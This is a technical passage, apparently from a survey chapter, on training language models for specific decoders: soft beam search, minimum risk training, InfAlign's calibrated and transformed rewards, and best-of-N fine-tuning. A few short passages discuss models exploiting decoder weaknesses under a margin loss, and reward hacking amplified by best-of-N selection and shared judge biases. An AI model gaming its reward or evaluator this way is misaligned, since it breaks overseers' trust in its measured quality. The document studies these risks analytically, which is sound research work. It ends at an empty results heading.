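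Beam search compares the total scores of rival sequences, but cross-entropy training never runs the search, so it cannot find the bad sequences that the search would rank too highly and lower their scores. This could make beam search do worse than greedy decoding, which exposure bias alone does not explain because both methods continue the model's own prefixes. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, also raise a concern about label bias, which comes from the softmax. Next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so the continuations of a wrong prefix share as much probability as those of a right one.

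### A continuous version of beam search

Goyal and colleagues wanted to train the weights on the loss that matters in use:

L(Beam(x, θ), y*)

Beam(x, θ) is the output of beam search for input x with weights θ, y* is the reference, and L is the Hamming loss, the number of positions where the output and the reference differ. In this form of inference-aware training, beam search stays fixed and only the weights change.

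Gradient methods cannot minimise this loss directly. At each step, beam search with a beam of k and a vocabulary of V tokens scores all k × V possible extensions of its partial sequences and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. A small change in the weights usually leaves that selection unchanged, so the loss is flat with occasional jumps, as it was for greedy decoding. Top-p truncation and best-of-N selection cause similar problems, which later sections cover.

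The solution was to replace each hard choice with a weighted average. Let s be the list of k × V scores and mᵢ the i-th highest of them. In place of the i-th best extension, the method uses weights over all extensions:

pᵢ = softmax(−α (s − mᵢ)²)

Scores close to mᵢ get large weights, and α controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose three extensions have scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. At α = 1, the weights for the top place are 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02. At α = 10, they are 0.92, 0.08 and almost 0, which is close to the hard choice. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so a gradient can pass through them.

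The rest of the search uses the same weights. Summing the weights for each old partial sequence gives that sequence's contribution to the new beam entry. The new entry's hidden state (the network's internal summary of the text so far) is the average of the old hidden states, weighted by these contributions. Summing the weights for each token instead gives the weights for averaging the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The program carries the Hamming loss forward in the same way, and at the end it averages the losses of the k entries, giving the most weight to the entry with the highest score.

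When α is small, training is smooth but the blended sequences look little like real beam search. As α grows, the soft loss approaches the true one, provided no scores are tied, but the flat stretches and jumps return. Goyal and colleagues therefore started with a small α and raised it during training. Since α works like 1/T, this amounts to lowering a temperature that exists only during training. Training with a large α from the start was unstable. The method also had to start from a model already trained with cross-entropy.

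The second task was supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,284 tags describing its grammatical role in the sentence. The table gives test scores, with a beam size of three in both training and testing.

| Training | Decoder | Supertagging (accuracy) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Greedy | 80.35 | 54.92 |
| Cross-entropy | Beam | 82.42 | 51.34 |
| Soft beam, α fixed at 1 | Beam | 82.65 | 54.08 |
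| Soft beam, α rising | Beam | 85.82 | 56.15 |

With the same decoder, training for the beam improved scores by 3.4 points in supertagging and 4.8 in finding names. Beam search had lowered the original name-finding score, so part of the second gain only recovered that loss, and the improvement over greedy decoding was 1.2 points. Supertagging improved very little when α was fixed instead of raised. Goyal and colleagues did not report greedy scores for the retrained models, so some of the gain may come from weights that are better under any decoder.

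They also tried a margin loss, which penalises the model when the best sequence found by the soft beam scores above the reference or too close to it. This lowered the score for finding names to 45.98. Their explanation is that the model can reduce this loss by making good sequences hard to find, because the loss is also low when the search finds only sequences that score well below the reference. Training with a decoder in the loop can therefore reduce the loss by exploiting the decoder's weaknesses.

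### Local and global normalisation

The soft beam still used probabilities that sum to 1 at every step, which is local normalisation. A globally normalised model multiplies unrestricted positive scores along the sequence and divides the product once, by the total over all possible sequences. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2019) compared the two. If the network reads the whole input before it generates anything, both kinds of model can in principle represent the same distributions, but they may differ in how easily they learn to cope with a narrow beam. When a bad prefix reaches the beam, a locally normalised model must give its next steps probabilities that sum to 1, and some of the resulting continuations may push better candidates off the beam, whereas a globally normalised model can give them all low scores.

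The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. A translation model trained with cross-entropy scored 27.62 BLEU with beam search, but 4.30 when the beam used the model's raw scores without the softmax. The 2019 paper therefore prepared a second starting model, with an extra penalty that kept the sum of the raw scores close to 1 at each step. The table shows German–English translation results from both starting models.

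| | Ordinary start | Start with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training for the beam | 27.62 | 26.63 |
| After, locally normalised | 29.28 | 27.71 |
| After, globally normalised | 26.24 | 29.27 |

The paper concludes that global normalisation works better when search is inexact. The right-hand column supports this, but the two approaches' best scores are practically equal, so a developer who can choose the starting point would gain nothing from global normalisation here.

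Global normalisation had a clearer advantage in supertagging when the network could read the sentence only up to the current word. When training began from the starting point with the penalty, it reached 85.50% accuracy, compared with 83.35% for local normalisation. When the network could read the whole sentence, the choice of normalisation made little difference. Training for the beam also made little difference, raising accuracy from 93.29% to at most 93.76%, because the better network already avoided most of the errors that search-aware training was meant to correct.

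### Margins, expected loss and a trained decoder

Wiseman and Rush ran ordinary beam search during training and penalised the model whenever the reference was about to fall off the beam. Their model gives sequences unnormalised scores. At each step, the reference prefix must outscore the last entry on the beam by at least 1. If it doesn't, training adds a loss, which can depend on how bad that entry is, and restarts the beam from the reference prefix. At the end, the full reference must outscore its best rival. The gradient passes through the scores of the two competing sequences, so the selection step needs no gradient. With a beam of five, this method raised German–English translation from 24.03 to 26.36 BLEU.

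Their experiments also show how closely the weights can fit one decoder. The next table gives development-set BLEU for restoring the word order of shuffled sentences. The loss compares the reference with the last entry on the beam, so a training beam width of 2 corresponds to greedy decoding.

| Training | Greedy | Test beam 5 | Test beam 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.11 | 30.20 | 31.04 |
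| Training beam 2 | 30.59 | 31.23 | 30.26 |
| Training beam 6 | 28.20 | 34.22 | 34.67 |
| Training beam 11 | 26.88 | 34.42 | 34.88 |

The model trained with the narrowest beam performed best under greedy decoding but worst with a test beam of ten, where even cross-entropy training gave better results. Weights trained for one decoder can therefore work poorly with another, even when both are forms of beam search.

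Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced minimum risk training to neural translation. The method minimises the expected loss of translations drawn from the model. For each source sentence, it samples up to 100 candidates, adds the reference, scores each one with a measure such as BLEU, and shifts probability towards those that score well. This gained up to 7.2 BLEU over cross-entropy on Chinese–English test sets, but only 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. All these scores come from decoding with a beam of ten, but the training objective contains no beam, so the method has the same gap between training and decoding as RLHF. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove that the usual form of the method, which rescales probabilities within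 the sampled set, does not optimise the expected reward. They also question where such gains come from. In their simulations with the basic policy gradient, training still tended to concentrate probability on the most likely tokens when the reward was constant and so carried no information about quality.

Gu, Cho and Li (2017), in *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, froze the translation model and trained a small network, the actor, to adjust its hidden state during decoding. The actor has one hidden layer of 32 units. At each step, it computes a correction from the translation model's hidden state and adds it to that state, and greedy decoding then picks the next token. BLEU provides no gradient, so they trained a larger network, the critic, to predict the BLEU score and used the gradient of its prediction to train the actor. The critic is unnecessary after training,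 so decoding takes little more computation than before. The actor improved greedy decoding and, to a lesser extent, beam search. It could also be counted as part of the model rather than the decoder, because it changes the next-token probabilities just as extra weights would. Training was unstable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Stable and Effective Learning Strategy for Trainable Greedy Decoding*, dropped the critic, ran a beam of 35 on the training sentences, and trained the actor to reproduce the candidate with the best BLEU score. With one German–English model, this raised greedy decoding from 27.15 to 28.36 BLEU. A beam of four reached 28.74 but ran at about half the speed.

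### Why the approach faded

Training with beam search was slow. With a beam of k, the soft beam takes roughly k times as long to train as cross-entropy, so Goyal and colleagues used a beam of only three. Wiseman and Rush's program processed 13,038 tokens per second with cross-entropy and 1,458 with a training beam of six. Minimum risk training also has to generate candidate outputs. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) found in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* that generating new candidates throughout training was 26 times slower than preparing them in advance, and improved results by 0.4 BLEU.

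The gains also shrank as models improved. Starting from a baseline as weak as Wiseman and Rush's, at about 24 BLEU, Edunov and colleagues gained 2.75 points with a version of minimum risk training, slightly more than the 2.33 from beam-search optimisation, a more specialised method. On their own stronger model for the same task, the gain was 0.61. For English–French it was 0.37, and it fell to 0.2 when they added self-attention to the network. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) still reports a record score for Chinese–English translation, but describes instability as a serious obstacle in large systems.

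These methods were also limited by their reliance on a reference answer. In tagging, each word has one correct tag, so it makes sense to compare outputs position by position. But a good translation can differ from the reference almost everywhere, and one extra word at the start puts every later word in the wrong position. Shen and colleagues suggest that their gains for French and German were smaller partly because those datasets had one reference per sentence, whereas the Chinese data had four. A chatbot's answer often has no reference at all, so beam-search optimisation has no correct prefix to keep on the beam.

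Sampling replaced beam search, first in training and then in use. Shen and colleagues already preferred sampled candidates to a list of the most probable translations, because sampling was faster on graphics processors and easier to program. RLHF also trains models on samples, and most users of chat models now receive sampled text, so training such a model for beam search would optimize it for a decoder few people use.

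Minimum risk training stayed in use longer, probably because it never depended on beam search. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) still used it to analyse automatic measures of translation quality. The original objective of minimum risk training, the expected score of the model's own samples, is also the objective of RLHF without the KL penalty.

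## InfAlign: changing the reward to suit the decoder

InfAlign is a form of inference-aware training that keeps the standard RLHF program but changes the reward to suit the decoder. Balashankar and colleagues presented the framework, which comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The beam-search methods needed special training programs, and most of them also needed a reference answer for every input. InfAlign needs neither.

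### Win rate after decoding

RLHF usually aims for a high average reward. InfAlign aims for a high win rate, the chance that a response from the trained model scores above a response from the reference model to the same prompt. Let w(y, z) be 1 if response y has a higher reward than response z, 0 if it has a lower one, and 1/2 if they tie. The ordinary win rate is the average of w(y, z) over exact samples from the two models. The inference-time win rate applies the decoder D to both models first:

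W(π) = E[w(y, z)], with y drawn from D(π) and z drawn from D(π_ref)

With best-of-4, the best of four responses from the trained model competes with the best of four from the reference model. Training maximises this win rate minus the usual KL penalty:

W(π) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

A small calculation shows how much the decoder can matter. Each response the reference model might give to a prompt has a rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), scaled so that the model's samples spread evenly over the ranks. One policy draws evenly from the upper half only. Another draws from the top tenth with probability 0.58 and from the remaining nine tenths otherwise, evenly within each part. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.7 from the reference, so their penalties are almost the same.

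| Decoder (for both models) | Win rate without the lower half | Win rate favouring the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Worst-of-4 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The two policies are practically equal under exact sampling, but the second is far better under best-of-4. This is because the reference model's best response out of four comes from the lower half only one time in sixteen, so a policy gains little by avoiding that half.

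Worst-of-N returns the lowest-scoring of N samples. It represents the experience of someone who samples many times and notices the worst result, though nobody would deliberately deploy it. A high worst-of-N win rate therefore means that even a model's poorer responses are fairly good. In the table, the policy that does best under best-of-4 has the lower win rate under worst-of-4, which suggests that one policy may not do well under both decoders.

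### A reward that depends on its own solution

The framework's main theorem is that for any decoder, some transformed reward makes ordinary RLHF solve the new objective. Part of the proof takes only a few lines. The optimal policy for a reward r under a KL penalty is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled. Let π* be the best policy for the inference-time objective, and define the reward

R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y))

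Then π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) equals π*(y), so ordinary training with R leads to π*. A suitable reward therefore exists, but computing it requires already knowing π*.

A second formula gives more to work with. Let R(y) be the derivative of the inference-time win rate with respect to π(y), the amount by which the win rate changes when response y becomes slightly more probable. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The marginal gain minus the marginal penalty, R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), must therefore be the same for every response the policy can produce. Rearranging gives

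π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

which is the RLHF solution with R in place of the original reward. This version requires a decoder whose output changes smoothly with the policy, so it excludes greedy decoding.

Under exact sampling, R(y) is the chance that y beats a sample from the reference model. It does not depend on the policy, so a developer can compute it before training. Under best-of-4, making y more probable helps only when y is the best of its group of four, and that depends on what else the policy produces. As the policy improves, a response that used to win its group will often lose. The correct reward therefore changes with the policy being trained, and finding either one requires knowing the other.

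### Ranks in place of scores

To get around this, Balashankar and colleagues first replace the reward model's score with a calibrated reward, which is the response's rank among samples from the reference model:

C(y) = E[w(y, z)], with z drawn from π_ref

A response that beats 90% of reference samples has a calibrated reward of 0.9. Calibration never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, and any increasing transformation of the original scores leaves the calibrated rewards unchanged. But calibration can change how responses to different prompts compare, because a raw score of 2 might be outstanding for one prompt and mediocre for another. When the researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts about helpfulness, the relation between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

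Calibration also gives the rewards a known distribution. If responses never tie and each one has a negligible probability, the ranks of reference samples are uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the language model or reward model. For example, 10% of reference samples have ranks above 0.9, and 20% have ranks above 0.8.

With ranks, it is easy to derive what best-of-N does to a policy. Here C(y) is the response's rank among samples from the policy itself. One sample has a rank of at most c with probability c. All N samples have ranks of at most c with probability cᴺ, which is also the probability that the best of them does. The derivative of cᴺ is N·cᴺ⁻¹, so best-of-N produces a response with density

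N · π(y) · C(y)^(N−1)

For worst-of-N, all N samples rank above c with probability (1 − c)ᴺ, and the same argument gives

N · π(y) · (1 − C(y))^(N−1)

Best-of-4 and worst-of-4 both multiply the density of a median response (C = 0.5) by 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. For a response at C = 0.9, the multiplier is 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92 under best-of-4 and 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004 under worst-of-4. Responses near C = 0.9 therefore matter a great deal under best-of-4 and hardly at all under worst-of-4.

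### Finding the transformation on a toy model

The second step is to replace the calibrated reward C with a transformed version Φ(C). We can choose Φ using a toy model instead of training a language model, because the results are the same for every language model with continuous rewards. Training with Φ(C) multiplies the reference model's density at rank u by exp(Φ(u)/β) and rescales, so its effect depends only on rank. Best-of-N, worst-of-N, the win rate and the KL divergence also depend only on rank. In the toy model, a response is a number between 0 and 1, the reference model draws it uniformly, and the reward is the number itself.

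Let F(u) be the probability that the trained policy's response has a rank of at most u. The best-of-N win rate is then

1 − N ∫₀¹ F(u)ᴺ uᴺ⁻¹ du

This formula produces the best-of-4 row in the table above. Its derivative gives the ideal transformation:

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ᴺ⁻¹ vᴺ⁻¹ dv

Φ and F still depend on each other. But on the toy model, a computer can find a consistent pair by guessing F, computing Φ from it, computing a new F from Φ, and repeating until neither changes.

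In the first round, the policy is the reference model, so F(v) = v. With N = 4, the integral gives Φ(u) = −(16/7)(1 − u⁷), which is −2.29 at rank 0, −2.27 at rank 0.5, −1.19 at rank 0.9 and 0 at rank 1. The reward barely rises over the lower half of the scale, and more than half of the total increase comes in the top tenth. In later rounds the policy is better, so F(v) is smaller in the middle of the scale and the reward is even flatter there.

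Balashankar and colleagues found that a simple exponential works nearly as well as the fitted transformation:

Φ(u) = e^(tu) for t > 0, and Φ(u) = −e^(tu) for t < 0

On the toy model, t = 5 was almost optimal for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β, so only the shape of the reward function matters. At t = 10, moving from rank 0 to 0.5 covers less than 1% of the reward's range, while moving from 0.9 to 1 covers 63%. This suits best-of-N, which discards mediocre responses. At t = −10 the shape is reversed, and moving from rank 0 to 0.1 covers 63% of the range. Training therefore concentrates on getting rid of the worst responses, as worst-of-N requires.

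An untransformed calibrated reward, Φ(u) = u, is best for the ordinary win rate, but it did worse than the exponential transformation under both best-of-4 and worst-of-4. So did Φ(u) = log u, the transformation behind best-of-N distillation, which the next section covers.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same kind of calibrated reward for a different purpose. It shows that when β is small enough, a broad class of increasing transformations Φ leads to the same optimal policy. The penalty is then so weak that nearly all the probability moves to the top ranks, and the shape of the reward further down has no influence. The choice of Φ should therefore matter most when the penalty keeps the policy fairly close to the reference.

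### The training procedure

The practical algorithm is called InfAlign-CTRL, for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning", and has three steps:

1. Calibrate. For each training prompt, draw K = 100 responses from the reference model and score them with the reward model. The calibrated reward of any new response is the share of those 100 that it beats.
2. Transform. Apply the exponential with a value of t that suits the decoder.
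3. Train. Run PPO with the usual KL penalty on the transformed reward.

Any RLHF program can carry out the third step, and the decoder never runs during training. A developer draws the calibration samples only once, without computing gradients. In the experiments, training was equivalent to 80 passes over the data, and calibration took about 29% of the total training time. That share would be larger in a shorter run.

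A hundred samples give only a rough estimate of a response's rank. A standard statistical bound guarantees with 95% probability that every estimated rank is within 0.14 of its true value. Typical errors near the top are smaller, around 0.02 at rank 0.95, but at t = 10 an error of 0.02 still changes the reward by roughly 20%. Responses that beat all 100 samples all get rank 1, however much better they are. This is a problem for large N, because half of the reference model's best-of-32 outputs rank above 0.978, and only about two of the 100 samples are likely to rank that high.

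Matrenok and colleagues used only 1 to 20 reference samples per prompt. When the training responses came from the reference model, more samples kept improving the results. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were enough, since most of the responses outranked the reference samples. The method used the calibrated reward without applying an exponential to it, as the exponential would have magnified errors at the top.

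### What the experiments found

Balashankar and colleagues used PaLM-2 S, a smaller version of Google's PaLM-2 language model, as both the policy and the reward model. They tested three tasks. Two came from Anthropic's dialogue data, with about 44,000 training examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and the third was summarising Reddit posts. For each task, the reference model was PaLM-2 S fine-tuned on the responses people preferred.

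The baselines were PPO with the raw reward; IPO, which targets the ordinary win rate; and BonBon and BOND, which train a model to imitate best-of-N. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged which responses were better. A weaker penalty lets any method gain more reward, so the researchers trained each one with several values of β and compared win rates at similar KL divergences.

| Task | Decoder | t | Largest gain over the best baseline |
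|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | 10 | 3 points |
| Summarisation | Best-of-4 | 10 | 8 points |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | −10 | 5 points |

These are the largest gaps at any point on the curves, so the typical gain was smaller. The harmlessness figure comes from a version that calibrated with each prompt's median reward.

Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the decoder. Under exact sampling, the calibrated reward without any transformation beat the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the best of them on summarisation. Putting prompts on a common scale seems to help PPO in general. The best evidence for the transformation itself comes from varying N on the helpfulness task with two models that differed only in their transformation. The model trained with t = 5 did better under best-of-2 and the one trained with t = 10 did better under best-of-4,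 as the toy model had predicted.

Both models also beat the other methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer who guesses N wrongly still gains something. That was not always true in Wiseman and Rush's beam-search experiments. The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4.

InfAlign tests one decoder that draws a variable number of samples, called rewind-and-repeat. It keeps drawing responses until one scores above the reference model's 85th percentile, or until it has drawn 32. Models trained with the exponential did better with this decoder too.

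The paper also compares InfAlign-CTRL with GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each prompt during training and compares each reward with the group's average. This partly calibrates the rewards but does not account for the decoder. The comparison used a restricted version of GRPO, with the sampling model held fixed and the same number of samples per prompt. Its ordinary win rate was about the same as InfAlign-CTRL's, but its best-of-4 win rate was lower. The restriction matters because GRPO normally samples from the policy as it improves.

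Another experiment tested whether calibration makes a reward model rely less on superficial cues. The researchers added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, and tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse response had the phrase. The calibrated reward models were more accurate. This is puzzling because exact calibration cannot change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. The benefit may come from how the calibrated models were trained, so the result does not show that using ranks protects against a flawed reward.

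Google never released PaLM-2's weights, so outside groups cannot repeat these experiments exactly, but Matrenok and colleagues provide independent support for the calibration step. Their method uses regression to fit the policy to the known form of the optimal solution. The regression requires the constant Z, which is normally impractical to compute, but with uniform ranks Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1). On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average before this training and 32.7% after, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that learns from preference pairs. None of these results involved a best-of-N decoder, so they do not test the transformation.

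### Recomputing the reward during training

The general theorem covers many more decoders than the InfAlign-CTRL algorithm, which requires a decoder that reweights responses by rank alone, such as best-of-N, worst-of-N or rewind-and-repeat. Temperature and majority voting don't meet this requirement. Temperature reweights tokens by their probability, and two responses of equal rank can have very different probabilities. Majority voting depends on how often an answer recurs. A suitable reward still exists for these decoders, but the toy model can't be used to find it.

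In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that InfAlign-CTRL is limited to best-of-N-type decoders, the win rate, and a single reward. With two rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the ranks for each reward are uniformly distributed, but the two sets of ranks are correlated, and the correlation varies by prompt.

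Their alternative is to recompute the reward as the policy changes. At each training step, the program draws a group of responses from the current policy, works out how much a little more probability on each one would improve the decoded result, and hands those values to GRPO as rewards. For the average best-of-N reward, the value for a response y is

−N ∫ C(r)ᴺ⁻¹ dr, from r(y) to the highest possible reward

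where C(r) is the share of the current samples that score at most r. Suppose four samples have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the decoder is best-of-4. The new rewards are −2.25, −2.19, −1.69 and 0. The result resembles the InfAlign transformation, with little difference among the poor responses and a large step at the top, but it comes from the policy's own samples and needs no toy model. The circularity does no harm here because each step uses the reward that is right for the current policy.

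Takakura and colleagues prove that the best-of-N objective is concave in the policy, so a method that could adjust the response probabilities directly would not get stuck at a local optimum. They list worst-of-N as not concave. In practice, training adjusts network weights, which control the probabilities only indirectly, and the proof does not extend to them. Their bound on the error from using few samples also gives no useful guarantee for best-of-4 with the eight samples per prompt they used, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

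An example in InfAlign shows how the decoder can help when users want different things. A response is a number y between 0 and 1. Half the users have the reward 1 − y², so they want 0, and the other half have the reward 1 − (1 − y)², so they want 1. Training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, which gives everyone a reward of 0.75. If each user instead receives whichever of two samples scores higher on their own reward, the best policy spreads its answers uniformly between 0 and 1, and everyone gets 0.83 on average. A user who takes only one sample from that policy gets 0.67 on average.

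The same trade-off appeared in a real model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca for various weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a best-of-4 decoder that selects by either reward. When evaluated with best-of-4, the model offered better combinations of the two qualities than an ordinarily trained model, but it did not outperform that model without best-of-4. A provider that later drops best-of-4 to save computation would therefore lose the improvement.

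### Ties and repeated responses

InfAlign's formulas assume that responses never tie and that each response has a negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with InfAlign, examines what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-4 returns the good one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. With ties counted as half, the calibrated reward of the good response is 0.75, and the density formula gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.75³ = 0.84. For the bad response, the formula gives 0.03, but the true probability is 0.06. The formula's two values therefore do not sum to 1.

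The error in the KL divergence can be much larger. For continuous responses, the divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 100 this is 3.62, but with only two equally likely responses the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound and that it is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much less than 1. This means every response's probability should be well below 1/16 for best-of-4, and well below about 1/1,000 for best-of-32. Long chat responses probably meet this condition, but short answers may not, and a model that always refuses certain requests with the same sentence may not either.

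Verifiers that mark answers only as right or wrong break the assumption completely, since all correct answers tie. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer has a calibrated reward of 1 − p/2 and a wrong one has (1 − p)/2, so the difference is always 1/2. A transformation can no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones and can only change how much weight each problem receives. At t = 10, the gap between the transformed rewards for right and wrong answers is about 55 times as large for a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time as for one that it solves 90% of the time. This weighting makes some sense for best-of-4, which almost always solves the easier problem, but the toy-model calculations no longer apply. The next section covers training methods designed for such rewards.

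### Errors in the reward

As in standard RLHF, InfAlign's KL penalty applies only to the policy. In the example at the start of this section, the policy that favours the top tenth has a divergence of 0.69 from the reference, but its best-of-4 output has a divergence of 2.31. Balashankar and colleagues considered penalising the decoded output but decided against it because they wanted the model to stay useful for other tasks and with other decoders. They add that such a penalty would reduce the problem to ordinary RLHF, with the decoded reference model in place of the reference model. Keeping the model useful is a good reason, but the choice leaves users less protected against a faulty reward.

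Training for best-of-N can make a rare flaw in the reward model more harmful. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are bad but receive the highest scores because of the flaw. Best-of-4 returns one of them whenever any appear among the four samples, which happens 4% of the time with the reference model, 8% with the policy that avoids the lower half, and 21% with the policy that favours the top tenth. Training increases the probability of the responses that the decoder will select, and it relies on the reward model most heavily at the top of the scale, where a few errors can do the most damage.

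Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study over-optimisation caused by the decoder alone. As one remedy, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes changing the decoder to a variant of best-of-N that eliminates reward hacking in theory, though it may be too conservative in practice.

InfAlign's experiments could have missed such a problem because PaLM-2 M, rather than people, judged the outputs. It agreed with the human preference labels about 77% of the time, about as often as human raters agree with each other on these tasks. But it belongs to the same family as the reward model and learned from the same preference data, so the two probably share some mistakes. A response that exploits a shared mistake would count as a win, whereas random mistakes by the judge would make real gains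 look smaller.

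## Training for best-of-N selection and pass@k

Suppose a model faces many problems that look alike to it. Method A solves a problem with probability 0.6, and otherwise method B solves it. With one attempt per problem, the model should always use A and succeed 60% of the time. With two attempts and a perfect verifier, always using A still solves only 60%, because the second attempt fails wherever the first did. If the model instead uses A with probability q on each attempt, the share of problems it solves in two attempts is

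0.6 (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4 (1 − q²)

This reaches its maximum of 0.76 at q = 0.6. But a single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is worse than always using A. Two specialised policies, one for each method, solve every problem with one attempt each.

| Strategy | One attempt | Two checked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
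| One policy for A and one for B | 0.50 | 1 |

In the last row, the single attempt comes from either policy with equal probability.

Training for one attempt conflicts with training for two only because the same policy must handle problems that need different methods. On a single problem, any change that makes one attempt more likely to succeed also raises pass@k.

InfAlign adapts training to best-of-N by transforming the reward. Other methods directly optimize the result of the whole group of samples, usually with rewards that mark each response as right or wrong.

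### The selected response as the training target

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model for a decoder that draws N responses and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Training cannot differentiate through this choice directly, because it is an argmax. But the probability of each response being the winner changes smoothly with the policy, and a simple formula approximates it:

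π_bon(y) ≈ π(y) exp(λ Q(y)) / Z

Here Q(y) is the response's rank among the policy's own samples, from 0 to 1. The constant λ is set so that the KL divergence from the policy equals that of real best-of-N, so λ is about 4.9 for N = 4 and 33 for N = 32. The approximation is fairly close. For best-of-4, it multiplies the density by 0.42 at the median and 3.03 at rank 0.9, compared with the exact factors of 0.50 and 2.92 from the previous section. At rank 1 it overshoots, giving 4.96 instead of 4.

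The supervised version of the method needs expert responses and a verifier. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log π(y) for each expert response, whereas this version raises the log-probability that the expert response comes out of best-of-N:

log π(y) + λ Q(y) − log Z

Best-of-N returns a response only if it beats the others in its group. Training therefore imitates the expert and also lowers the probability of responses that the verifier would score above the expert's. The last term balances this by applying the opposite update to the responses that best-of-N currently returns.

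The reinforcement learning version maximises the true reward R of the response that the verifier selects. The two scores can differ: during training, R might compare the final answer with a known solution, while the verifier is a learned model that will also be available in use. With r for the verifier's score, the gradient is

E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)] − λ E[(R(y) − b) · 1{r(y′) > r(y)} · ∇log π(y′)]

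where y is the selected response, y′ is an ordinary sample from the policy, b is the average reward of selected responses, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first part is the usual policy gradient applied to selected responses. The second part takes account of the selection. If the selected response was better than average, training lowers the probability of anything the verifier would have ranked above it. Dropping the second part would create a sampler mismatch.

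### The gradient for right-or-wrong rewards

If the verifier and the reward are the same right-or-wrong check, training needs no approximation. Let F be the probability that a single response is wrong. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability 1 − Fᴺ, and

∇(1 − Fᴺ) = N Fᴺ⁻¹ ∇(1 − F)

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of single-sample success, ∇(1 − F), where F is the probability that one sample fails. Training for best-of-N multiplies this gradient by N Fᴺ⁻¹, which depends on how hard the prompt is.

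| Success rate of one response | Multiplier, N = 4 | Multiplier, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.88 | 23.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | below 0.0000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

With N = 32, the objective has almost no use for further progress on a problem that the model already solves half the time.

Chow and colleagues give two formulas for this case, and both agree with the derivative. Let g₊ be the average of ∇log π over correct responses and g₋ the average over wrong ones. Since ∇(1 − F) = (1 − F) g₊, the gradient of 1 − Fᴺ is N Fᴺ⁻¹(1 − F) g₊. Their first formula uses only the correct responses that best-of-N returns, and gives each the weight N Fᴺ⁻¹(1 − F) / (1 − Fᴺ). Best-of-N returns a correct response with probability 1 − Fᴺ, which cancels the denominator and leaves the same gradient.

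The second formula uses wrong responses as well. It gives a correct response the weight N Fᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − Fᴺ) and a wrong one N F / (1 − F). Best-of-N returns a wrong response with probability Fᴺ, so the expected update is

N Fᴺ⁻¹ g₊ + (N Fᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − F)) g₋

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so (1 − F) g₊ + F g₋ = 0. Substituting for g₋ turns the second term into −N Fᴺ g₊, and the total is again N Fᴺ⁻¹(1 − F) g₊. The second term's plus sign raises the probability of wrong responses, but this only offsets an excess in the first term.

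The paper's pseudocode has a minus sign there. As written, it multiplies the correct gradient by (1 + F) / (1 − F), which is 1.2 for a prompt with a 90% success rate and 19 for one with a 10% success rate. The gradient for each prompt still points in the right direction, but hard prompts get far more weight than they should under the objective. The paper's verbal explanation, that training moves probability away from incorrect responses, fits the minus sign better than it fits the derivative.

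### Results with Gemma 2B

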